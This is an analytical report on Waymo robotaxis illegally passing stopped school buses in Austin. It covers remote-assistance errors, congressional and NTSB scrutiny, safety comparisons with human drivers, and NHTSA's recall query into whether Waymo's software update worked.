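Senator Edward Markey, a member of the same committee, had sent Waymo and six other companies questions about remote assistance the day before the hearing. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's global head of operations, replied on February 17 that the car can use or reject an agent's advice, and that it resolves most of its requests for help before an agent answers.

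According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and half in the United States. The company measures their performance by correctness and handling time. Both measures are reasonable, but the second rewards quick answers, and an agent who looks only briefly can miss a strobing lamp.

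Waymo's policy is to log every exchange between an agent and a car, and to immediately decertify any agent who makes a mistake. The agent must retrain before returning to live work. Waymo has not said whether it decertified and retrained the agent in Novi. Retraining one agent would also do little to fix a confusing prompt or a poor picture, which other agents would face too.

McNamara also pointed to a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at one of the remote assistance sites and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice. The audit examined training and daily operations and checked that agents were not driving the cars remotely. The letter gives no figure for how often the agents' answers are right.

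Markey had asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, calling the information confidential. The East Oltorf Street incident had happened five weeks earlier. Waymo might argue that it was not a near miss, since no child was close to the car in the published account. The NTSB made the agent's answer public two weeks after the letter.

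At the end of March, Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that the incident cast doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It does, but mainly for advice that a car cannot easily check. Waymo's examples of refusal involve paths. In one, an agent suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. It is harder for a car to check an agent's answer about a school bus's lamps, because it requests that answer when its own reading of them is uncertain. Waymo's safeguard therefore protects better against collisions than against false information that makes an illegal move look legal.

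The Senate report also raised the questions of whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither is a likely cause. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licenses work in the Philippines. Waymo says the typical one-way delay to its US centers is about 150 milliseconds, and the car was stopped in front of a bus that kept its signals on throughout.

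Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and said he was preparing a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill would set standards for agents' locations, connection speeds and qualifications, and would require companies to report more. The rules on location and connection speed would probably have made no difference on January 12. Requiring companies to report how often agents give wrong answers would at least show whether the wrong answer that day was unusual.

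At the same hearing, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued that the companies that develop and deploy driverless cars are the drivers. On that view, Waymo is the driver whether the error began in its software or with its agent. The source of the error still matters for preventing another, because the recall changed only the software.

### From March to November 2026

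On March 25, another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin ISD bus while children were getting on. The NTSB added the case to its investigation, Talk1370 reported, and the number of publicly known cases in Austin reached at least 25. Waymo said it would keep working with the district and the NTSB.

Waymo has not announced any specific change to its remote assistance in response to the January error, such as a new prompt or confirmation by a second agent. The company says the violations have stopped, and in November 2026 it said it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

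The claim covers roughly 20 weeks of school, excluding summer vacation. At the fall 2025 rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time, so if the claim is accurate, the rate has clearly fallen. The problem may not be gone, however. Even if violations still occurred at an average rate of one every ten school weeks, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none in 20 weeks.

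Waymo's claim also covers only citations, which leave out any illegal pass that no camera caught and perhaps Atlanta's mailed notices of violation. NHTSA has since said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, but the public tally for Austin is 19 violations before that date and six known ones after it. The agency must therefore know of incidents missing from the district's published counts.

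### The NTSB investigation

The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23 and said it would send investigators to Austin to gather information on a series of incidents, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. It released a preliminary account on March 3. The investigation covers the January 12 incident in full, as well as similar incidents involving Austin ISD buses.

Some later reports treat the preliminary account as a conclusion. School Bus Fleet wrote that the NTSB had "found" that the car sent a prompt to a remote agent and received the wrong answer, and Markey's office used the same verb. The sequence of events is well supported, because it rests partly on video and the NTSB quotes both the prompt and the reply. But the NTSB warned that the information could change, and it has not determined a probable cause. It could blame the agent, the wording of the prompt, the software's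 acceptance of the answer, or some combination. It could also reach different conclusions about the incidents in which no one has reported remote assistance.

Talk1370 reported that the NTSB investigation began in 2025, apparently confusing it with NHTSA's. The station also reported that the NTSB was reviewing other failures in Austin, including vehicles that drove past lowered railroad crossing arms.

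The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed the Austin case as ongoing in April 2026, and the agency's account of what happened on January 12 was still marked preliminary in September. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between January 2027 and January 2028.

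## How Waymo's record compares with human drivers'

On January 23, 2026, the day the NTSB opened its investigation, Mauricio Peña responded to the reports from Austin by telling KXAN that Waymo was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers," Blad reported.

Waymo has not published figures that would support this claim. Publicly available data suggest that its cars did far worse per vehicle than Austin's human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars did about as badly as human drivers in the fall of 2025 and probably better from January 2026. The fairest measure would be how often a car passes a stopped bus when it meets one, and only Waymo has the data to calculate that for its cars.

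### The evidence Waymo offered

Peña said that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents in question had involved a collision. Earlier that month, a spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians compared to human benchmarks." Neither statement included the rate at which Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses.

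The lack of collisions means little because illegal passes rarely end in one. Austin ISD's bus cameras had led to about 97,000 citations since 2016 and recorded cars hitting two students early in the program, neither of whom was seriously injured, according to Fox 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. If those were the only cases, about one in 48,500 cited passes hit a student. At that rate, the chance of any collision in the 26 known passes by Waymo's cars in Austin in the 2025–26 school year was below one in 1,000.

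The total of 26 includes the January 14 violation, which seems to be missing from the district's mid-January count of 24. The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets in early March, before the violation on March 25.

The pedestrian figure comes from a safety page that Waymo updates regularly. Through December 2025, its driverless cars had five crashes that injured a pedestrian in 170.7 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 66 over the same distance. By June 2026, the totals were seven for Waymo and 93 for human drivers, according to the company. Waymo takes the human rate from police crash reports and traffic data for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for unreported injury crashes.

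Independent research supports the general claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

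A fleet could handle school buses much worse than human drivers do and still have an excellent crash record. Crash statistics don't include a car that drives past a stop arm without hitting anyone, and fatal crashes at school buses are too rare to affect them. Between 2015 and 2024, 77 school-age pedestrians died in school-bus-related crashes, according to NHTSA's *School Bus Safety*. That is about one death for every 400 billion miles that Americans drive, and Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026.

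On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a Santa Monica elementary school. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates, using a model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model covers only the driver's reaction after the child appeared, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

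### How often people pass stopped buses

The main national figure comes from a one-day count organized by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services (NASDPTS). Each state asks its school bus drivers to record every illegal pass they notice, using a standard form. In the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 drivers, about a quarter of the national total, reported 56,024 passes, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*.

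NASDPTS scaled this up to all bus drivers and multiplied by 180 school days to estimate 38.4 million illegal passes a year. Its estimate two years earlier was 45.2 million. In nearly 64 percent of the passes in the latest count, the vehicle came from the front of the bus, as the Waymo car did on East Oltorf Street.

The count is a rough guide. Drivers take part voluntarily and must watch the children and the traffic while they count. The survey also does not record how many stops each bus made or how many cars encountered it. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, told a school transportation conference that the count was a start but that researchers also needed these baseline numbers and video.

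Austin ISD's camera citations give a much lower rate than bus drivers' counts. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January 2026, or about 0.15 per bus per day across 519 buses and roughly 90 school days. Bus drivers in the national count reported 0.55 each, and drivers in Texas reported 1.3 in April 2024, according to TexEdNews' *Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times*. Much of the gap probably arises because BusPatrol and the police screen out cases before a citation is issued, though Austin motorists may also obey the law more often than other Texans.

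The number of violations detected also depends on the camera. BusPatrol's *How Austin ISD Gained Greater Visibility into Dangerous Driving Around School Buses* reports 0.37 detected violations per bus per day, compared with 0.17 for the district's previous cameras on the same buses. BusPatrol sells the system, so it has an interest in this result. But a difference this large makes it unsafe to compare Austin's totals from different years.

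Kris Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that the district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and had now recorded a little over 7,000. He linked the lower number to fewer repeat offenders. The newer figure appears to cover only the first half of the school year, so it does not show a decline.

Austin's citations for the 2025–26 school year are a better basis for comparison than the national survey, because the same cameras and police officers recorded passes by both Waymo's vehicles and other drivers.

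### Per vehicle and per mile

In *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, published in School Transportation News, the columnist Jim Harris compared violations per vehicle. Between mid-August and February 10, about 8,000 drivers illegally passed a school bus in Austin. Harris divided this by the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin to get one violation per 263 vehicles. Waymo had 25 violations and, by his figure, just over 100 cars, or about one violation per four cars. He concluded that Waymo's rate was 65 times as high.

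That ratio depends heavily on the size of Waymo's fleet. Koopman used 200 cars, which would cut the ratio to about 33. Waymo had 300 cars in Austin by April 2026, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), which would cut it to about 22. The fleet was growing, and Waymo has not published monthly fleet figures for Austin. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles belong to people who live outside the district and rarely meet its buses, so counting them makes human drivers look better than they are.

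A robotaxi also spends much more of its day on the road than a private car. With 300 cars, Waymo averaged about 5,600 miles per car per month in early 2026, roughly seven times the monthly miles driven per U.S. resident. A car that drives more encounters more school buses, so a comparison per mile is fairer.

Waymo's cars had driven 3.22 million miles in Austin by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 10.72 million by December. They had 23 known violations in the 7.5 million miles between, or 3.1 per million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the national estimate of 38.4 million illegal passes a year works out to 12 per million miles. By this measure, Waymo's rate was about a quarter of the rate for human drivers, even though the faulty software was on the road for much of the period.

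But that compares Waymo's camera citations with passes that bus drivers counted by eye. Comparing citations with citations gives a different result. There is no published mileage for human drivers in the school district, so it has to be estimated. Koopman put the population of the relevant area at about 700,000. At the national average of about 9,600 miles per resident per year, those residents would drive some 3.4 billion miles in six months. The district's 7,000 citations would then equal 2.1 per million miles. By this estimate, Waymo's rate is about one and a half times the human rate.

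Even this gap may not be real. School buses rarely stop on freeways, and Waymo's driverless miles in Austin were on ordinary streets. If a third of the residents' miles were on freeways, the two rates on ordinary streets would be about equal.

Waymo's rate then fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Its cars drove another 5.07 million miles in Austin from January to March 2026, based on Waymo's later total, and had three known violations, or 0.6 per million miles. This supports the spokesperson's claim in January of "material improvement" since the update.

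| Measure | Waymo in Austin | Human drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per vehicle, August 2025 to February 2026 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 263 | Waymo 22 times worse |
| Per million miles, July to December 2025, against the national survey | 3.1 | 12 | Waymo 4 times better |
| Per million miles, July to December 2025, against Austin citations | 3.1 | About 2.1 | Waymo 1.5 times worse |
| Per million miles, January to March 2026, against Austin's fall citation rate | 0.6 | About 2.1 | Waymo 3.5 times better |

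Much less evidence had been published when Peña made his claim on January 23. Since the end of the rollout, Waymo's cars had passed six stopped school buses in perhaps 3.5 million miles, or 1.7 per million miles. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been between 0.6 and 3.7, a range that includes the human rate. Waymo may have had better data, but the public data did not justify his confidence.

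### Per encounter

Mileage is only a proxy for how drivers behave when they encounter a stopped school bus, because a car that works mostly at night could drive a million miles without encountering one.

Peña's figure of "thousands" of encounters a week allows a very rough estimate of how often Waymo's cars failed to stop. If the number was between 2,000 and 9,000, Austin's share would be 200 to 900, since the city accounted for about a tenth of the fleet's miles in late 2025. At the fall average of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would have passed between one bus in 130 and one in 600. For January to March, the range is about one in 700 to one in 3,300. If Peña was also counting buses that were moving or had their signals off, the true failure rates were higher.

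There is no comparable figure for human drivers. If, hypothetically, each Austin bus met 50 cars a day while its signals were on, the citations would mean that about one driver in 330 passed illegally. With 20 cars a day, it would be about one in 130. Both rates are within Waymo's range for the fall, so it is impossible to tell whether Waymo or human drivers did better in that period.

In the January 12 incident, five human drivers and one Waymo passed the bus, and the Waymo was the first to stop, according to the NTSB. These counts do not show whether human drivers or Waymos are more likely to pass a stopped school bus. The NTSB did not report how many drivers stopped and waited, and it examined this stop because a Waymo had passed the bus. One of the five human drivers was following the Waymo and drove on after it did.

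Waymo could settle much of this question, but it has not published how many stopped school buses its cars meet in each city, how many they pass, or the data on human drivers that its Safety Board considered before the recall. Its cars may also have recorded other drivers at the same stops, and counting how many of those drivers passed the bus would show how people and robotaxis compare in the same light and traffic.

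### Koopman's criticism

Koopman objected that Waymo had answered a question about illegal passing with a statistic about crashes. He compared this to a driver who contests a school bus ticket by arguing that he has passed stopped buses dozens of times and not hit a child yet. He also noted that Waymo's statement to FOX 7 Austin said only that the company was "invested in demonstrating" that its cars outperformed people around school buses, not that they did. Peña made that stronger claim about a week and a half after the violation that prompted the FOX 7 statement.

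Koopman also rejected the average driver as the standard, arguing that a robotaxi has to be at least as safe as "a careful and competent human driver" in each situation, not just on average. A careful driver stops for a school bus practically every time, so Waymo's record in the fall failed this test regardless of how other drivers behaved.

On its safety page, Waymo defends the comparison with all drivers on the grounds that it measures how the cars change safety on today's roads. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a city is better off with robotaxis, but a poor way to decide whether to tolerate a particular fault, since a fleet could prevent many ordinary crashes and still needlessly endanger children at bus stops. Waymo uses a stricter standard in its research on avoiding collisions, where it compares its cars with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, as it did in Santa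 Monica.

The reasons people give for passing stopped school buses should not apply to robotaxis, which is another argument for a stricter standard. Harris cited an NHTSA study in which over 30 percent of drivers did not care, 25 percent were in a hurry, 24 percent did not know the law and 12 percent were distracted.

Koopman proposed that Waymo treat stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle until it had proved that a fix worked. The cars could avoid scheduled stops, since school districts publish their times and places, or treat every stopped school bus as if its signals were on. The second approach would have kept the car on East Oltorf Street waiting even after the remote assistant answered incorrectly, if the car had recognized the vehicle as a school bus.

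He was less convincing in arguing that Waymo's past mileage is weak evidence about its current software. A new release can bring new faults, as the one in August did. But over roughly 100 million more miles in the first half of 2026, Waymo's pedestrian injury crash total rose by two, while the human benchmark rose by 27. The crash record has held up through several software changes, though it does not measure illegal passing.

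Waymo has continued to cite that record. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management, told Axios in April that officials sometimes learned about the cars from social media posts about problems, and that the aggregate data showed the cars were making roads safer.

### Repeat offenders

Travis Pickford of the Austin ISD police acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 violations, out of more than 7,000, looked like "a small drop in the bucket." But he told The Texas Tribune that the Waymos "were not learning." About 98 percent of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, he said, while Waymo's cars kept passing buses.

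The 98 percent figure does not show that tickets change how people drive, though they may well do so. Koopman estimates that only about 1 percent of the area's drivers got a ticket. If tickets had no effect and the people who received one went on driving like everyone else, about 99 percent of them would still have avoided a second. Many also got their first ticket late in the semester and had little time to get another.

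Pickford's comparison is stronger as a point about software, because a single fault can recur across Waymo's fleet until the company fixes it. Pickford says Waymo paid each ticket on time, so the company knew about the violations. At $300 each, 25 tickets cost Waymo $7,500, too little to influence a company of its size.

Pickford's comparison also leaves out that a successful update to Waymo's shared software improves every car, while a ticket can improve the behavior of only one driver. Waymo's rate fell sharply after December, and it is hard to imagine thousands of separate human drivers improving as much in the same few months.

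### What an illegal pass risks

Deaths from illegal passing are rare. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin. The agency attributed 61 deaths to illegal passing from 2000 to 2023, and almost half of the victims were pedestrians under 18, according to The Verge.

School buses are often a greater danger to children at stops than passing motorists are. An annual survey by the Kansas State Department of Education recorded six deaths during loading and unloading in 2023–24. Motorists passing illegally killed three of the children, and the children's own buses killed the other three, according to School Transportation News' *6 Student Deaths Reported in Latest School Bus Loading, Unloading Survey*. School buses caused all six deaths recorded the following year, according to School Transportation News' *6 Students Killed in Danger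 Zone, All by School Buses*.

Drivers illegally pass stopped school buses roughly 40 million times a year, and 3.6 children a year die as a result, or about one per 11 million passes. At that rate, Waymo's 26 known passes in Austin added very little to the expected number of deaths. But some passes are far more dangerous than others. Passing an empty sidewalk from three lanes away poses almost no danger compared with driving on while a student is still in the road, as a Waymo did on South First Street. These figures also leave out injuries, which are more common than deaths.

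## The federal review of whether the recall worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether Waymo's update had adequately corrected the school bus fault. It announced the query three days later. It also closed PE25013, the preliminary evaluation it had opened almost 13 months earlier, which had run about five months past the agency's target. NHTSA had published no findings from the new query by early December.

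### What NHTSA counted

NHTSA wrote in its opening document, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing school buses that had their red lights flashing or a stop arm out. "A majority" of the incidents it found during PE25013 happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. The agency will now assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal.

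The total remains confidential. The document lists eight Austin ISD citations under "other" incidents, far fewer than the violations the district counted, and no one has explained the gap. NHTSA may have included in that category only the citations Waymo had not reported itself, to avoid counting any incident twice.

In the published counts, however, most violations came before the rollout ended. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 before and about ten after. If NHTSA included all 25, it must know of at least 26 later incidents, most of which have never appeared in the news. If it included only some of the 25, fewer later incidents would make a majority.

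A majority of incidents after the rollout also does not by itself show that the update failed, because the period after the rollout may have been much longer than the period before it. Austin had about 13 weeks of school from the start of term in August 2025 to November 17. The number of school weeks after that depends on when NHTSA stopped counting incidents, which it has not disclosed. Waymo's answers to NHTSA's questions were due on January 20, 2026, but the evaluation stayed open until November. The table shows what a bare majority would mean for three possible end dates.

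| End of NHTSA's count | School weeks after the rollout | Share of incidents after the rollout if the weekly rate had not changed | Weekly rate after the rollout if the share was just over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2026 | About 6 | 32% | 2.2 times the earlier rate |
| End of May 2026 | About 23 | 64% | 0.6 times the earlier rate |
| November 6, 2026 | About 34 | 72% | 0.4 times the earlier rate |

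So the same phrase could describe a problem that doubled or one that shrank by more than half. The table is rough because it applies Austin's school calendar to the whole country and starts in August 2025, although NHTSA had asked Waymo for three years of incidents. Waymo's fleet also grew, so the rate per car was lower than the last column suggests.

### Why the query covers fewer cars than the recall

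The query covers 2,895 vehicles with the 5th Generation ADS, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). That is 172 fewer than the 3,067 in the recall, and neither NHTSA nor Waymo has explained the difference.

The figure of 2,895 may be the number of recalled cars still in service. Waymo would then have retired about one in 18 of them over the year, which is plausible, but no published source confirms it. The figure is not the current number of cars with that system, since the construction zone recall that NHTSA acknowledged in June 2026 covered 3,871 of them.

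St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, wrote that the query covered nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. That share fits the June total. The query covered about 65 percent of the 4,488 driverless vehicles that Rivers reported at the end of November.

If NHTSA finds a second fault, a remedy limited to the 2,895 cars would leave out more than a third of the fleet. Cars that joined the fleet after November 2025 never had the recalled software, but they and the 6th Generation cars may share the second fault with the older cars.

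### Waymo's reply

Waymo responded that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. It said it would answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recall procedures should work for driving software that changes over time, St-Pierre reported.

A count of citations misses some events. According to Waymo's recall filing, the first event it tied to the fault, on September 22, 2025, "did not result in a citation," and the company knew of it only from monitoring its own cars.

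Even in Austin, BusPatrol and the police screen the footage before anyone issues a citation. In a city whose buses have no cameras, a pass goes unrecorded unless an officer or a bus driver notices it. Waymo kept adding cities during 2026, so a growing share of its driving may have been in places where no one counted these passes.

Waymo did not disclose how many times its cars had passed stopped school buses since March, ticketed or not, according to its own records. That number would be a better measure than citations. The absence of citations is still good news for Austin, where the same cameras had repeatedly caught the cars the previous fall.

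### What a recall query can lead to

In its recall query, NHTSA has to find out whether Waymo's remedy worked and, if cars still passed school buses, why. It does not have to establish that the software had a safety defect in the fall of 2025, because a recall query starts from a defect that the manufacturer has already admitted.

NHTSA can demand the same kinds of records as in a preliminary evaluation, with the same daily penalties for incomplete answers. Its request would probably resemble the letter it sent Waymo on December 3, 2025. The most important records would cover the later software releases and every change Waymo has made to how its cars respond to school buses.

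NHTSA can close the query if it is satisfied with the remedy. Otherwise, it would normally press the company to file a new recall or expand the old one. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch also described such a demand as a possible result.

If Waymo refused, NHTSA's next step would depend on what had gone wrong. If the remedy had not cured the reported defect, the agency could use a process in the US Code to decide whether Waymo had "reasonably met the remedy requirements." Any interested person may present information and arguments, so Austin ISD or a parent could take part. NHTSA, which exercises the Secretary of Transportation's powers, can choose how to judge the remedy. If it finds the remedy inadequate, the law says the Secretary "shall order" the manufacturer to take specified action.

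An order to improve the old remedy might not help if a different defect caused the later incidents. NHTSA would then need to make a new defect decision. Under section 30118 of the US Code, it can order a recall only after giving the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. This route is slower, and Waymo would have more to contest, because it has admitted only the fault in its filing.

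Another part of the law is poorly suited to robotaxis. Under *49 USC 30120*, a manufacturer that does not repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it free of charge or refund the purchase price, less depreciation. If a vehicle is still not properly repaired 60 days after someone brings it in, that counts as initial evidence of unreasonable delay. These rules protect buyers of faulty cars, but Waymo owns its cars and would owe the refund to itself.

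### The query into Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA had used a recall query on driving software before. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the cars an update with more alerts and controls. In April 2024, the agency closed the investigation that led to the recall and opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the update was adequate. It cited its own preliminary test results and crashes in cars that already had the update.

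NHTSA was concerned partly because Tesla owners had to opt in to some of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That problem can't arise with Waymo, which controls the software in every car. Waymo also can't attribute an incident to an inattentive driver, although it may attribute one to a remote assistant.

NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left related updates out of its recall. It could ask Waymo a similar question about any "significant improvements" around school buses made after November 17, 2025.

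The Tesla query also suggests that an answer may take a long time. It was still open in the fall of 2025, about a year and a half after it began.

### Whether the update cured the reported fault

The remedy failed if any updated car yielded to a school bus, then drove on while the bus's signals were still active because the car's software had determined that the car was in another vehicle's way.

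Video from a bus camera can show that a car yielded and then drove on, but not why. The car's logs should show whether the software had determined that the car was in the way just before it set off. NHTSA could check the logs from each later incident for that determination. It could also ask Waymo to replay the fall 2025 encounters in simulation with both the August software and the update. In the cases Waymo attributes to the fault, the old version should drive on and the new one should wait. If the old version also waited, the simulation would not be reproducing the fault and would provide little evidence that the update fixed it.

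Finding no such case would be reassuring only if the cars had met enough stopped buses. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate at about 3/*n*. Peña told the Senate that Waymo's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, the cars would have had 68,000 encounters in 34 school weeks. If none showed the fault, it could still be occurring up to once in about 23,000 encounters. That would be a very good result, provided Waymo's logs reliably record the determination and most of the encounters involved buses with active signals.

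There is also some doubt about what NHTSA would be testing. Waymo stated in its filing that its cars receive the latest software release, so by November 2026 they were presumably no longer running the version that contained the remedy. A later release could have improved the remedy or undone part of it, much as the August 2025 release had exposed the original fault. The remedy might therefore have been inadequate in December 2025 even if the cars stop properly today, or adequate then even if they do not stop properly now. This is probably one reason Waymo wants to discuss recall procedures, which are simpler when the remedy is a part that stays in the car.

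Koopman wrote in January 2026 that the claimed improvements had "not stopped the flow of incidents." That is a fair criticism of Waymo's effort as a whole, but it does not show that the fault behind the recall remained, because a car can pass a stopped school bus for other reasons.

### Whether Waymo defined the fault too narrowly

NHTSA opened PE25013 to examine how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses in general. Waymo's recall covered only one software error, related to blocking other vehicles, that made yielding cars proceed too soon.

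That explanation does not cover at least one later incident. On East Oltorf Street in January 2026, the car stopped, then passed the bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. This matches the behavior described in the filing, but the published cause is different. Incidents in which the car never slowed match neither the behavior nor the cause.

How much this matters depends on whether NHTSA defines the defect as the car's behavior or as the cause of that behavior. The agency can show a defect without finding an engineering cause, so it could define this one as driving past a school bus with active signals. Every later pass would then be evidence that the recall was incomplete. This definition suits the purpose of the law, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the car misread the lamps or gave too much weight to getting out of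 the way.

Waymo can reasonably object that no single update could fix a defect defined so broadly. If every illegal pass counted, one failure in a million encounters would keep the recall open, although the law prohibits only unreasonable risk. If a company had to find every other possible cause before filing, it would also take longer to report the one it already knew about. A wrong answer from a person in Michigan is not clearly a defect in a car, though the software's reliance on that answer might be.

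Waymo (2026) defined the defect more broadly in its report on freeway construction zones, which allowed for two causes. That definition was still too narrow, and the company had to file the separate recall over closed lanes in November 2026. Waymo could similarly file a second school bus recall without any finding that the first update had failed to fix the problem it was designed for.

To judge the definition, NHTSA would have to sort all the incidents by cause, including those from before the update, and find out when Waymo learned of each cause. On December 1, 2025, nine days before the date on Waymo's filing, a car with the new software passed a school bus in Austin. If Waymo's engineers knew by December 10 that this car had a different problem, the company reported too little. If they worked it out only in January, the filing may have been reasonable at the time, and NHTSA would ask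 why Waymo didn't file a second report.

The public record gives a cause for only one of the later incidents, the one on East Oltorf Street, and that account is preliminary. It supports the view that the recall was too narrow slightly more than the view that the update failed. The NTSB may publish causes for the other Austin incidents it is investigating, but probably only NHTSA and Waymo know the details of most of the later incidents NHTSA counted.
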